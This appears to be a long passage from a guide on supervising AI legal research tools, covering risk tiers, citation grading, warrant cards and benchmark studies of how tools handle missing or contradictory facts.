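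Clio, which sells legal software and promotes its own AI product in the article, would swap the ratings for LLC agreements and offer letters. It argues that an LLC agreement involves a known set of choices about management, tax and voting, which software can fill in once it has the client's details, while an offer letter may involve stock, a non-compete clause and an employee in another state. The point about offer letters is persuasive despite Clio's commercial interest. Its case for trusting AI with LLC agreements is weaker, because Clio gives no error rates and a tool with good client information can still apply the wrong state's rule.

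A rating by document type is also assigned before the draft exists, so it can't reflect errors in that draft. Board minutes that record the wrong vote are still a "highly suitable" document, and a firm that took that rating as permission to check lightly could miss the mistake.

### Lawyer-in-the-Loop and a scheme for privacy

The "Lawyer-in-the-Loop" model, a 2026 proposal for practising lawyers, comes closer to separating difficulty from harm because it has a list for each. The first list ranks tasks from most to least reliably performed by AI. Formatting, template-based drafting and summaries of supplied text are at the top. Research summaries and contract clauses are in the middle, and case citations, jurisdiction-specific analysis, calculations and strategic advice are at the bottom.

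The second list is a plan for introducing AI in three phases of rising risk. A firm starts with administrative work such as scheduling and client intake, moves to research and first drafts, and ends with client-facing work. Second-phase output needs full verification before it reaches a client or a court. Client communications then go through an approval process, and litigation documents through a detailed checklist. Under the plan, the firm must never automate court filings, ethical decisions or strategic judgments.

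The two lists can conflict on the same task. Putting an appeal deadline in a lawyer's calendar counts as scheduling, which has the lowest risk, but also as calculation, which is in the least reliable group. The model has no rule for choosing between them. It also ranks document formatting and strategic advice, but it relies chiefly on studies of legal questions, including the one by Magesh and colleagues, and those studies did not measure how well AI does either task. Like the other two schemes, it assigns a category before anyone has looked at the sources behind the answer.

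Some tiers concern confidentiality rather than correctness. *Assessing Risk & Protecting Personal Data* (Cook, 2026) proposes risk levels for the ABA's confidentiality rule, modelled on the European Union's AI Act and based on the task, its purpose and the data involved. A memo in a medical malpractice case might be limited risk if the lawyer keeps the client's medical details out of the tool, and high risk if she includes them. Summarising case law carries minimal or no risk if it involves no client data. That makes sense for privacy, but the summary can still misstate the holding, so a firm should not reuse its privacy tiers as supervision levels.

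### When sorting by type goes wrong

A question can look routine but involve a contested issue. For example, offer letters for a junior sales representative and an incoming executive may use the same form, but the executive's may contain a non-compete clause that is unenforceable where she lives. When the classifier is uncertain between two types, the usual remedy is to choose the one that needs more checking. This remedy works only if the classifier is uncertain, and a routine-looking question may not produce any uncertainty.

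The protocol therefore also needs triggers that move a question up after a closer look, such as a word like "reasonable" or "excusable" in the governing rule, a connection to a second state, or an answer that mentions conflicting decisions. Catala has formal triggers of this kind. A program reports a conflict when two exceptions to an encoded rule both produce a result, and an empty result when the rule's own condition is not met and no exception applies. Heydari and Leowald interpret a conflict as an ambiguity that someone must resolve and an empty result as a gap in the statute. Either should take the question out of the calculation category. The program will not detect a vague term that somebody has encoded as if its meaning were settled.

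Assigning tasks to a higher tier by default causes over-supervision, and if a firm sends every form letter to a senior lawyer, people will soon work around the rule. The criteria for escalation should be specific enough that most ordinary offer letters do not meet them.

Lawyers need to split compound questions so that each part gets its own type. "Can the company still appeal?" contains a lookup, a calculation and, if the deadline has passed, an application of the excusable neglect standard. A classifier that assigns only one type may label the whole question a calculation and miss the hardest part. The combined answer needs at least as much checking as its most demanding part, because one wrong step can make the conclusion wrong.

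Clio similarly says the committee's low rating for merger agreements confuses negotiation, which needs human judgment, with drafting, which becomes mechanical once the parties have settled the deal's structure and agreed in principle who bears which risks. Splitting the task that way is sensible, but terms agreed in principle often leave real choices to the drafter. For example, the parties may have agreed to cap the seller's liability without deciding which claims fall outside the cap. Somebody who knows the deal still has to read the complete agreement.

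A draft also requires reclassification when a new use changes its harm rating. Runyon notes that a translation tool can move from research support to high-risk decision support. A lawyer might use one to see whether a foreign-language email is relevant, which needs only a spot check. If she later alleges fraud based on one verb in the email, she needs a qualified translator to confirm that verb's meaning. The type of task is the same, but the harm rating has changed. A change of audience can also require reclassification.

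Her colleagues will notice such a change only if they know what the earlier check was for. A label on the file can record the original question, the approved use and the review the text received, but the label is lost when someone copies a paragraph into a new document. The safest rule is to treat unlabelled AI text as unclassified and assign it to a higher risk tier by default.

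## Grading the evidence behind an answer

The evidence grade rates the sources behind an answer, whereas a classifier can assign the question type and harm rating without opening any sources. A lawyer or a program grades each pair of claim and cited source separately, so a long answer may need a dozen grades.

Not every sentence in an answer needs a grade. *Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) proposes checking only "consequential" claims. In a tool for lawyers, these are the statements that would need authority in a memo, a brief or an advice letter. The deadline for an appeal is consequential, but a definition of the word "appeal" usually isn't.

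### Six checks on one citation

To check that a cited case exists, software can look up the volume and page number in a case-law database, but it also has to compare the case names, because the numbers may belong to a different case. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, describe a citation to *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* whose volume and page number belong to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* They also planted errors in excerpts from real appellate briefs and tested whether AI models with access to a case database and web search could find them. Every model except the smallest caught more than 80 per cent of the nonexistent cases and mismatched names.

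Software that has the full text can check whether a quotation is accurate by comparing the words. GPT-5 caught 95 per cent of the quotations in which Liu and colleagues had swapped a word or two for synonyms, but only 53 per cent of the wrong page references. It missed the rest mostly because it lacked access to the page numbers, which for many cases only Westlaw and LexisNexis have.

Someone has to read a source to find out whether it supports the claim. Westlaw's AI tool reported that the court in *Bragg v. Linden Research* had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in what they made in the online game Second Life, but Magesh and colleagues found that the judge was only describing an announcement by the defendant. In another answer, the tool gave the opposite of the Supreme Court's holding in *Robers v. United States*. Software can point a lawyer to likely problems. In the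 test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 caught 83 per cent of the misstated holdings, but only about 41 per cent of everything it flagged was a planted error. A lawyer also still has to decide whether a holding on one set of facts extends to another.

A source should also be graded on whether it is binding in the relevant court. A program can read the name of the court that issued it and look up which courts must follow that court. Deciding whether the passage is part of the holding or a passing remark takes legal judgment, and *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) lists this need for judgment among the reasons a misapplied real case is harder to catch than an invented one. The tools have failed even at the mechanical part. Westlaw's tool produced the claim that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on a federal question, which no state court can do.

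A citator shows whether the cited case is still good law, but not whether every rule mentioned in it is. When Lexis+ AI applied the overruled *Casey* test, it cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a later case that describes *Casey*. *Reynolds* had a positive citator symbol because it is still good law. Magesh and colleagues saw Westlaw's tool state rules from overruled cases with no citation, which leaves the lawyer with no case to look up. They suspect that the software removes citations to flagged cases after writing the text. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* argues that designers should build legal hierarchy and dates into the retrieval step instead of leaving each user to check them.

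One check is whether other authority contradicts the answer. Lexis+ AI wrote that only state courts can hear private lawsuits under the federal statute on telephone marketing, but the Supreme Court had already held in *Mims v. Arrow Financial Services* (2012) that federal courts can hear them too. The check covers only authority that someone has found. Software can list decisions that disagree with a source, but a lawyer has to judge whether the conflict is real or the facts differ.

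### From six checks to one grade

These four grades are an illustration, as the supervision levels were:

1. **Strong:** the source passes all six checks.
2. **Limited:** the source is real, accurately quoted and in force, but it supports only a narrower claim, is merely persuasive in this court, or conflicts with other authority.
3. **Failed:** the source does not exist, does not contain the quotation, does not support the claim or is no longer good law.
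4. **Unverified:** nobody could complete one of the checks, and the source did not fail any other.

The worst result on any check sets the grade, because an average could still give a respectable score to a case that a higher court had overruled.

Magesh and colleagues collected an example from Lexis+ AI, an answer about a California driver who cannot produce identification. According to the answer, police may make a limited search of places in the vehicle where the driver could have hidden a wallet, as the court had allowed in *Arturo D.* The answer cited *People v. Lopez*, the 2019 decision in which the California Supreme Court overruled *Arturo D.* The table compares that citation with a more obvious mistake, citing *Arturo D.* directly.

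| Check | *Lopez*, as the tool cited it | *Arturo D.*, cited directly |
|---|---|---|
| Exists | Yes | Yes |
| Quotation accurate | No quotation to check | No quotation to check |
| Supports the claim | No, the court rejected the rule | Yes |
| Binding in California state courts | Yes | No longer |
| In force | Yes | No |
| Contradicted by other authority | Not needed | Yes, by *Lopez* |
| Grade | Failed | Failed |

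A firm that relied on a citator alone would catch the *Arturo D.* citation but miss the *Lopez* citation, because *Lopez* is good law.

Suppose a lawyer in Oregon cites *Lopez* correctly, for the point that police may not make such a search. The case exists, remains in force and supports her point, but an Oregon court does not have to follow a California one. If she presents the case as persuasive, the grade is "limited". If she presents it as binding, the citation fails because the source does not support that claim.

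### Why a model's confidence is a poor substitute

An experiment by Demir suggests why it would be risky to rely on a language model's stated confidence, although doing so would take much less work than running six checks. Each question in the CaseHOLD dataset shows a passage from a court opinion with the description of a cited case's holding removed, and the model must pick the right holding from five. In 1,670 of 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case. Every question also had a "none of these" option.

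Six generative models picked a holding in 38 to 86 per cent of the questions that had no correct answer. On a passage citing *In re Bernal*, all six chose the same wrong holding, so a lawyer who checked one model's answer against another's would have got the same wrong answer.

Demir did not ask those models for a confidence score in the main test. Demir also tested four "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of text. The most cautious, Jev, picked a wrong holding 30 per cent of the time and chose "none" for 26 per cent of the questions that did have a right answer. The probabilities were still useful, because these models generally gave "none" a higher probability when the right holding was missing. However, Demir cites other research in which Jev's confidence stayed high even when the question contained no relevant information, and rewording a question changed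 how well such probabilities matched reality.

A lawyer could reasonably use a well-tested probability to decide which citations to check first. The probability can't replace the checks, because a single number does not identify what is wrong with the source. A model trained mostly on older texts may also assign a very high probability to a rule that a court has since overruled.

### What independent tests have measured

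Magesh and colleagues distinguished correctness from groundedness, two properties that people often confuse. A response is correct if it is factually right and relevant, even if it answers only part of the question, and incorrect if it contains any false information. They then rated the correct responses for groundedness. A grounded response cites legal documents that support its main propositions and apply to the question. A misgrounded response cites a source that does not support the claim or does not apply, and an ungrounded response cites no source for its main propositions.

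Magesh and colleagues count a response as hallucinated if it is incorrect or misgrounded, meaning that it cites a source that does not support it. For example, an answer that says the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage is correct and grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*. If it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, it is correct but misgrounded. Their definition of hallucination is much broader than what LexisNexis meant when it advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, a claim they say could be true only in the sense that the links lead to real documents.

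The researchers registered 202 questions publicly before running them, to show that they had not picked questions because the tools got them wrong. Eighty were general research questions, 70 had answers that depended on jurisdiction or date, 22 contained a false premise and 30 asked for simple facts. People with legal expertise graded the answers by hand. An independent grader agreed with the original label on 85 per cent of a sample of 48 answers.

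Lexis+ AI gave correct and grounded answers 65 per cent of the time, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research 42 per cent and Ask Practical Law AI about 20 per cent. Ask Practical Law AI gave no answer or no source for 62 per cent of the questions. Westlaw's tool, which had a 33 per cent hallucination rate, also wrote the longest answers, and a longer answer has more chances to contain a false statement.

These figures are out of date, because the tests ran between March and May 2024 and LexisNexis released a new version soon afterwards. The study also doesn't provide a general rate of bad citations, because the graders rated groundedness only for correct answers. A partial answer could count as correct, so a tool did not necessarily lose marks for an omission.

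Vals AI's *VLAIR* (October 2025) appears to be the most recent independent measurement of citation support in research tools. It compared Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT with a group of lawyers on 200 US research questions. According to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), law firms and academics graded the answers blind. Accuracy made up 50 per cent of the score, "authoritativeness" (how well sources support the answer) 40 per cent, and appropriateness 10 per cent.

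Vals AI's *Alexi* (2025), a results page for one of the products, reports that Alexi scored 77 per cent overall and 80 per cent for accuracy, compared with 69 and 71 per cent for the lawyers. A firm should not read the overall score as a rate of sound citations, because given the study's weights and Alexi's accuracy score, a total of 77 is compatible with an authoritativeness score from the high sixties to the low nineties. The study also left out Westlaw and Lexis, the two tools US lawyers are most likely to have.

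Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, did test those two, but measured whether the answers were right and not whether the citations supported them. On 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance law, Westlaw's survey tool was right 58 per cent of the time and Lexis+ AI 64 per cent. Asked whether Alaska's statutes let the state deduct overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefits, Westlaw's tool wrongly answered yes and cited unrelated sections. Westlaw was at some disadvantage because Afane and colleagues had to cut the background they gave with each question to fit its 300-character limit.

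### Recording why a source supports a claim

A grade is more useful if a second lawyer can see the reasons for it. In a paper at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, Taranukhin and Shwartz propose a way to record those reasons. They argue that researchers should treat legal hallucination as a failure of "legal warrant", not simply as a factual error or a bad citation. Warrant relates a claim to an authority in a legal context, which includes the jurisdiction, court, date and stage of the case. A claim has warrant if the authority exists, supports the claim, applies in that context, is current on that date and has the legal force the answer gives it.

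Their main example involves the 60-day appeal period for federal cases involving the government. A user who has lost a case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether she has 30 days to appeal. The tool answers yes and cites the ordinary 30-day rule. That rule is real, current and about appeal deadlines, but it does not govern her case. The same answer and citation would have been correct if she had sued a private company.

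Taranukhin and Shwartz would give each claim one of seven support labels. Support is direct if the source states the claim and its conditions are met, and inferential if the claim follows from the source through a step such as a definition. It is partial if the source backs only a narrower claim. Three more labels cover sources that contradict the claim, discuss the topic without addressing the claim, or are out of scope. The last label covers unsettled law. In the four-grade scheme above, direct and inferential support would pass the support check. Partial support and unsettled law would lead to "limited", and the other three labels to "failed".

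The result is a "warrant card" for each answer. For the Veterans Affairs answer, it might look like this:

| Field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Legal context | Federal civil case; judgment entered 1 May 2026; opponent is a federal agency |
| Claims | "You have 30 days to appeal" |
| Authority links | Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A) |
| Support label | Partial: the rule covers ordinary civil cases |
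| Status of the source | Binding federal rule, in force |
| Response policy | Narrow the claim and give the 60-day period |
| Risk note | After day 30 the user may give up an appeal she could still file |

The response policy records whether the tool should have answered, narrowed the claim, asked for a fact, warned, corrected a false premise or abstained. A blanket refusal would score badly here because the tool could have given the 60-day rule. A losing argument can still have warrant if the answer describes current law accurately, presents the argument as an argument and discloses contrary authority.

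Taranukhin and Shwartz do not want a full card for everything. Translations, explanations of vocabulary and document summaries may need a lighter record than advice on deadlines or litigation strategy. That is sensible given the time a full card takes. For a narrow research benchmark, they estimate 10 to 20 minutes per question to draft the claims and source links, and another 20 to 40 minutes of legal review for difficult questions. At that pace, a firm could spend an hour on the card for one hard answer.

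Their evidence is thin so far. They wrote 18 answers to six questions by hand and extracted 42 pairs of claims and authorities from them. All 18 answers passed the checks that sources existed and were on topic, but by their labels only seven responded to the question in the right way. They designed the questions to produce that gap, so the pilot shows that people can apply the labels but doesn't measure how often real tools fail. They also concede that the idea matters less if the labels rarely change how systems compare.

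*Jurisdiction-Sensitive Legal AI* (Kuzma, ICML 2026) proposes a fuller record. For each conclusion, the system would produce a structured argument tied to one jurisdiction. The argument would cover the sources and their ranking, along with anything that could defeat it, who has the burden of proof, the procedure, the period in which the law is valid, and the language. Tests specific to that jurisdiction would then determine whether the record is acceptable.

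Kuzma's main argument is mathematical. Scoring only the final answer is a projection that maps each full record to its conclusion, *q*. Many records map to the same *q*, so a correct *q* doesn't show that the argument behind it was sound. Suppose two answers both conclude that a client can still appeal. One applies the 60-day period because a federal agency is a party. The other applies the 30-day period and miscounts the days. A test that scores only the conclusion would give them equal marks, although the second method could give the next client a wrong answer.

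A lawyer therefore cannot carry a conclusion from one legal system to another just because the texts look similar. She has to rebuild the argument from the second system's own sources or report that no acceptable argument exists. Kuzma derives fourteen evaluation criteria from this and applies them qualitatively to known failures of legal AI, but does not measure whether the criteria reduce errors. For most domestic questions, a warrant card would probably be enough. The longer record seems most useful in cross-border work, where the ranking of sources or the burden of proof may differ.

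### Blocking an answer that has no citation path

*Falkor-IRAC* (Bose, 2026) describes a prototype for Indian law that gives the software a veto. IRAC stands for issue, rule, analysis and conclusion, the usual parts of a legal argument. A language model extracts these parts from court judgments, and the software stores them in a graph that connects cases, rules and statutes with labelled links such as "overrules" or "conflicts with".

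When a user asks a question, the software retrieves related cases from the graph and instructs a language model to write an answer citing only those cases. A program called the Verifier then checks whether the graph contains each cited case, whether a later case overrules it, whether the cited cases conflict, and whether any cited statute has lapsed. If a case is missing or a statute is out of date, the model can revise its answer up to twice, and the system abstains if the problem remains. A conflict does not block the answer, but the user sees a warning.

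Under the formal definition, a claim is valid only if the graph contains a path that supports every part of it and includes no overruled case or repealed statute. The worked example appears to fall short of that definition. A user whose bail application failed in a lower court asks whether he can apply again. The system answers that he can go to the High Court if he shows fresh grounds or changed circumstances, and it cites *Kalyan Chandra Sarkar v. Rajesh Ranjan* (2004). Bose's printed queries confirm that the graph contains the case, that nothing in the graph overrules it, and that section 439 of the Code of Criminal Procedure is in force. None of them tests whether the case supports the point about fresh grounds, yet the Verifier reports a confidence of 1.0.

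The result for the statute also looks out of date. India replaced that code on 1 July 2024, so for most new cases the Verifier should have reported the statute as repealed. The veto cannot account for changes in the law that are missing from the graph.

Bose tested the prototype on 51 judgments of the Supreme Court of India. Seven of the ten questions, including all four about bail, hit the 300-second time limit on an ordinary computer without a graphics processor. Of the three that finished, only one produced citations that the Verifier could check, and both of its citations were in the graph. The other two ended without a verified answer. In a separate test, the Verifier accepted all eight real case names that Bose entered and rejected both invented ones.

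These tests show that the lookup works on a very small scale. A faster machine might fix the timeouts, but the bigger gap for grading evidence is that the tests checked only whether the graph contained a case. Bose did not compare the prototype with an ordinary retrieval tool and left measuring conflict detection for later.

### When the database lacks the source

A system that blocks every answer it cannot trace will also block sound answers. With 51 judgments in the graph, it would block most correct statements of Indian law. Bose acknowledges that a missing path does not mean a claim has no basis in law.

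Much larger databases have gaps too. The test by Liu and colleagues included 132 genuine citations that a lookup in CourtListener, the Free Law Project's free collection of US court opinions, did not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9 per cent of them as hallucinated. GPT-5 flagged 25 per cent and confirmed 40 of the citations by searching elsewhere. Official lists can also be incomplete. Government lawyers spend more than six months compiling the survey of unemployment insurance laws that Afane and colleagues used as their answer key, yet it left out five states with laws on self-employment assistance. A checker that relied on it would have rejected correct citations to those statutes.

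A claim is graded "unverified" when a lookup finds nothing. The record should name the database and the date of the search, and somebody should try a second source, such as a commercial database or the court's own files. The claim can stay in an internal note with its label attached, but not in a court filing, because a lawyer has to find and read a case before she cites it.

Sometimes a tool makes a true claim but cites the wrong source. For example, an answer about same-sex marriage that cites *Miranda* should fail even if the claim is true, because the grade measures the evidence for the claim and not its truth. The reviewer should then replace the citation with *Obergefell* and grade the answer again.

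The objection is strongest for people who cannot afford a second source. Liu and colleagues report that commercial providers routinely charge up to $100 per query, and that CourtListener has no information on whether a case is still good law. A small US firm without a subscription would therefore have to leave many genuine citations "unverified". Strict grading would be much less of a burden in Canada, where the non-profit database CanLII offers free judgments from every jurisdiction, with generally complete coverage since 2001.

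## Finding missing facts, missing authority and unknown jurisdiction

An answer can be wrong even if every source in it earns a strong grade, because it depends on information nobody supplied. Suppose a lawyer asks an AI tool whether a former employer can stop her client from joining a competitor. The tool replies that courts enforce a non-compete clause if its duration and geographic area are reasonable, and cites three Minnesota decisions. The decisions are real, they support the rule, and no later court has overruled them. But Minnesota bans most non-compete clauses that employees signed on or after 1 July 2023, and the lawyer didn't give the tool the date her client signed.

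Reading the three decisions will turn up nothing wrong with them, so a reviewer checking for gaps starts from the question and works out what information is needed to answer it.

### Three kinds of gap

The signing date is a missing fact, and the lawyer can get it by asking her client. If the tool never retrieved the 2023 ban, the answer is also missing authority. A citator might not warn her, because the old decisions still apply to older clauses. If she never said where her client works, the jurisdiction is unknown. The tool may have assumed Minnesota from the employer's address, while the client works across the border in Wisconsin, where courts still enforce reasonable clauses.

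A gap is decisive if filling it could change the outcome. For a missing fact, the simplest test is to try each plausible value and see whether the answer changes. If the client signed in Minnesota in 2024, the clause is probably void however long it lasts, so nobody needs to look up its duration. If she signed in 2019, the difference between one year and five could decide the case. Filling one gap can make another decisive, so the test has to be repeated after each new fact. It works badly for missing authority, because nobody can try out the possible holdings of a case they have not found.

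### A checklist for missing facts

The most developed method for finding missing facts comes from unemployment insurance, which pays benefits to people who lose their jobs through no fault of their own. State adjudicators decide who qualifies, often from incomplete accounts by the worker and the employer. Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) present the method, SPEC (Structured Prompting for Evidence Checklists), in *Learning When Not to Decide*. They worked with Colorado's labour department, which gave them its internal guide for training adjudicators.

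Software first retrieves the statutes, guidance and case law that govern the claim, and keeps each multi-part rule in one piece. A language model then does three jobs in separate steps:

1. **Checklist:** it lists every requirement and consideration in those passages, without assessing any of them.
2. **Fact check:** it compares each item with the facts and marks it satisfied, quoting the relevant fact, or unaddressed. It then marks each unaddressed item as critical or irrelevant. An item is critical if a statute or precedent requires it or if it could decide the outcome.
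3. **Supervisory review:** it checks the earlier marks and can overturn them in either direction.

If a critical gap remains, the system outputs "inconclusive" and lists what the adjudicator needs to find out. Otherwise, it decides the claim.

In one of the paper's examples, a worker quit within a week of a permanent pay cut from $35 to $25 an hour, in an area where the job usually pays $32 to $38. She may qualify under the Colorado rules if the cut was unreasonable and she objected to it. The marks below show how the fact check might go.

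| Checklist item | What the file contains | Possible mark |
|---|---|---|
| Did the cut apply to her alone or to everyone in the same class of job? | Nothing | Unaddressed, critical |
| Did she object to the new terms? | She quit within a week | Unaddressed, but the reviewer might infer an objection |
| What was the employer's financial position? | The employer cited "budget constraints" | Unaddressed, because there are no details |
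| Did she lose overtime or shift pay that the employer had guaranteed? | The cut was to her hourly rate | Irrelevant |

The model also follows rules against guessing. It accepts a stated fact as true unless another stated fact contradicts it, but it must not treat silence as evidence for either side. A rule about the severity of misconduct requires facts about how often it happened, how far it went and what the worker intended. If the worker and the employer disagree on a decisive point, that counts as a critical gap.

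A firm would need to change the formal definition slightly before using it. Afane and colleagues define the gap as *G* = {*r* ∈ *R* : *r* is not satisfied by *F*}, where *R* is the set of legal requirements and *F* the set of facts. Taken literally, that includes requirements the facts contradict. If the file shows that the worker accepted the pay cut in writing, the adjudicator has no missing fact to look for and can deny the claim. A law firm's checklist should therefore mark each requirement as met, not met or unknown.

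### What the tools did with incomplete claims

Afane and colleagues wrote 250 questions about Colorado's rules. They withheld one to four critical facts from 56 per cent of the questions, so the right answer to those was "inconclusive". They gave four AI platforms the same legal materials, then retested three with stronger instructions that told the model to defer when critical information was missing.

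| System | Correct on complete cases | Correct on incomplete cases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% |
| NotebookLM | 90% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% |
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, stronger instructions | 90% | 44% |
| Gemini 3, stronger instructions | 88% | 65% |
| GPT 5.2, stronger instructions | 68% | 90% |
| SPEC | 89% | 89% |

With the ordinary instructions, the four platforms averaged 15 per cent on incomplete cases. Sonnet 4.5 denied benefits in 94 of 139 such cases, although none contained a disqualifying fact. The prompt may partly explain the low scores, because it asked for a "clear determination" and did not mention deferring. Newer models may do better. But lawyers often phrase questions the same way, and few add that the tool may decline to answer.

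The stronger instructions made GPT 5.2 over-correct. It caught 90 per cent of the incomplete cases, but its accuracy on complete ones fell from 85 to 68 per cent. Another variant, which added gap-finding instructions to a prompting method that explores several lines of reasoning, caught 96 per cent of the incomplete cases but got only 53 per cent of the complete ones right. Sonnet 4.5 instead improved on both kinds of case, though it still missed more than half of the gaps.

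SPEC also ran on Sonnet 4.5, so its 89 per cent came from the procedure, not a better model. The separate reviewer mattered most, and accuracy on incomplete cases fell to 70 per cent when the researchers merged the review with the fact check.

Afane and colleagues cite a study in which real adjudicators sought more facts in 87 per cent of claims, and infer that SPEC's advantage would be even larger in practice. It would be larger against the ordinary prompts, but not against the most cautious systems. If 87 per cent of claims were incomplete, SPEC would still score 89 per cent overall, and GPT 5.2 with stronger instructions would score about 87 (0.87 × 90 + 0.13 × 68), so SPEC's lead would shrink from nine points to two. A program that deferred on every claim would also score 87 per cent without deciding any of them, so anyone testing a gap check should keep the results for complete and incomplete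 cases separate.

The method depends heavily on the guide. Colorado's adjudicators have one that lists the relevant facts for each kind of case, but most law firms have nothing like it. A firm could write checklists for questions it sees every week, but if a checklist omits an item, the software will not check for it. The test cases were also tidier than real files, because the researchers removed facts cleanly from complete stories. In practice, a fact is often present but vague, or the parties dispute whether it matters.

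### Questions that lack essential details

Lawyers' questions to research tools are usually much shorter than a benefits file. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of language models from Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw, and reports a test called Query Sufficiency. The test measures whether a model names the facts that are missing from a legal question and needed to answer it, such as the jurisdiction or a party's status, instead of answering confidently.

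The twelve models scored between 47.4 and 59.4 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 95.9 on multiple-choice questions from the US bar exam and 56.2 on this test. Scores on different tests are not strictly comparable, but bar exam questions contain all the facts a candidate needs, so a high mark there is no evidence that a model will notice a missing fact. Model size did not help much. The smaller Thomson model came first, ahead of the larger one at 57.9 and Claude Opus 4.8 at 57.0. Thomson Reuters ran the comparison on its own product, so an independent repeat would be useful.

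The table of results gives one score per model, with no separate rates for missed gaps and false alarms. Those two errors have very different costs. A false alarm makes the lawyer answer an unnecessary question, while a missed gap can lead to wrong advice. A firm that tests its own tools could combine them in an F2 score, a standard measure that penalises misses more heavily:

F2 = 5*TP* / (5*TP* + 4*FN* + *FP*)

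*TP* is the number of gaps the tool catches, *FN* the number it misses and *FP* the number of false alarms. Suppose 50 of 100 test questions contain a decisive gap. One tool catches 40, misses 10 and raises no false alarms, so its F2 is 200 / (200 + 40) = 0.83. Another catches all 50 but raises 10 false alarms, so its F2 is 250 / (250 + 10) = 0.96. Each tool makes ten mistakes. On the more common F1 score, which weights both kinds of error equally, their results would be nearly the same, at 0.89 and 0.91.

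However, a tool that flagged all 100 questions would also have an F2 of 0.83 (250 / 300), because it would catch every gap while raising 50 false alarms. Lawyers would soon stop reading its warnings, so the firm should also count false alarms.

### Facts that contradict each other

A file can also contain contradictory information, such as two different dates for the same signature. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving Versus Verifying*, tested both missing and contradictory facts with short US income tax problems. They started with 91 sound cases, then made 78 versions with a necessary number removed and 108 with a contradictory statement added about marital status, filing status or dependants. Six models had to return the tax due, or an empty answer if the facts did not determine it.

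In one case, Alice earned $39,212 in 2017 and filed separately from her husband, so she owed $6,621. When the researchers removed her income, GPT-5 mini returned no figure. When they added that the couple filed jointly but kept the statement that they filed separately, it returned $6,621 again without indicating any problem.

That was typical of the four models that did well on the sound cases. They returned an empty answer for at most 15 per cent of the contradictory cases, and for 63 to 76 per cent they gave the answer to the original case, which had no contradiction. When the researchers asked the same models only whether the facts in the same cases were complete and consistent, the models reported 75 to 83 per cent of the contradictions.

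Sadowski and Chudziak do not settle why solving and checking differ so much. They suggest that a missing number stops the calculation, whereas two conflicting statements still give the model something to use at every step. That might also help explain why the models in the Colorado study deferred so rarely. A model can't calculate tax without an income, but it can write a fluent decision on a benefits claim without knowing whether the worker objected to her pay cut.

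The remedy they tested adds only a second call to the same model, asking it to check the facts. If the reply is "contradiction", the software withholds the answer. With this check, all six models withheld an answer in 71 to 83 per cent of contradictory cases, while accuracy on the sound cases fell by at most about five percentage points. Solving each problem three times and abstaining when the answers differed caught only 11 to 35 per cent of contradictory cases, but the comparison may be unfair to that method because most of the models ran on a setting that minimises variation between runs.

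With the check, the four strongest models caught 95 to 97 per cent of the contradictions over joint and separate filing, but only 30 to 59 per cent of those over dependants. Some of those misses are defensible, because a file that mentions a child and also says "no dependants" may be consistent. A child counts as a dependant only if she meets tests of age and support.

The same second call was useless for finding missing facts, because it labelled 80 per cent of the sound cases "missing", often citing details such as itemised deductions that a strict reader could ask for. An open question about whether anything is missing will nearly always get a yes, since no file contains everything. SPEC avoids many of these false alarms by asking about listed requirements and discarding the irrelevant ones. A firm could reasonably use the simple check for contradictions and a checklist for missing facts.

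### When the controlling authority is missing

Missing authority is harder to detect, because no form can list the cases that a search should have found. The closest test is Demir's experiment, described earlier, in which the correct holding was sometimes missing from the options. In a pilot with 1,000 questions, GPT-6 Luna also had to state its confidence. When none of the holdings was correct but it picked one anyway, its confidence averaged 91 per cent.

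Demir then tried to reduce those errors by using two models. The software accepted an answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash only if a cheap decision model gave the same answer, and otherwise sent the question to a person. The share of questions with a wrong citation fell from 18.4 to 9.4 per cent, but the share sent to a person even though the right holding was on the list rose from 3.0 to 12.7 per cent.

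Whether that is a good trade depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary review. Demir calls this ratio *k* and scores each arrangement as *k* × wrong citations + unnecessary reviews. If the two errors are equally bad (*k* = 1), Gemini alone scores 21.4 per 100 questions and the pair scores 22.1, so the second model isn't worth having. If a wrong citation is five times as bad, the scores are 95.0 and 59.7, and the pair is better. At ten times, the best arrangement for most pairs of models sends more than half the questions to a person and cuts wrong citations to about 2 per cent or less. Nobody has measured *k* for legal research, so each firm has to choose its own value, though a missed controlling case in an appeal is surely worse than five unnecessary lookups.

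The experiment covers only part of the problem, because lawyers doing real research don't start with a list of options. Authority can also be missing because the search covered the wrong court or a later decision changed the rule. Even with the second model, nearly one answer in ten was wrong, so agreement between two models doesn't show that the research is complete.

### When nobody knows the jurisdiction

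Sometimes a lawyer cannot yet tell which state's law governs. Her client might live in one state, work in another and have a contract that names a third. She can find out whether the difference matters by asking the same question under each state's law. If the answer is the same in all of them, she can continue without deciding which law governs.

The benchmark by Afane and colleagues, a separate study from SPEC, shows that fifty-state survey tools can't be trusted with this, although they seem ideal for it. The two commercial tools, whose low accuracy the previous section reported, made opposite kinds of error. Westlaw's survey tool found 91 per cent of the unemployment insurance laws in the official answer key, but about half of its "yes" answers were wrong by that key. Lexis+ AI gave far fewer wrong "yes" answers but found only 29 per cent of the laws.

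For example, many states have an alternative way to count earnings for workers who would otherwise not qualify. The answer key listed 38 such states. Westlaw's tool named 49, including 37 of the 38. Lexis+ AI named 19, only 15 of which were in the key. A lawyer relying on Westlaw's list would have told some clients about rules that do not exist, and one relying on the Lexis list would have missed real ones.

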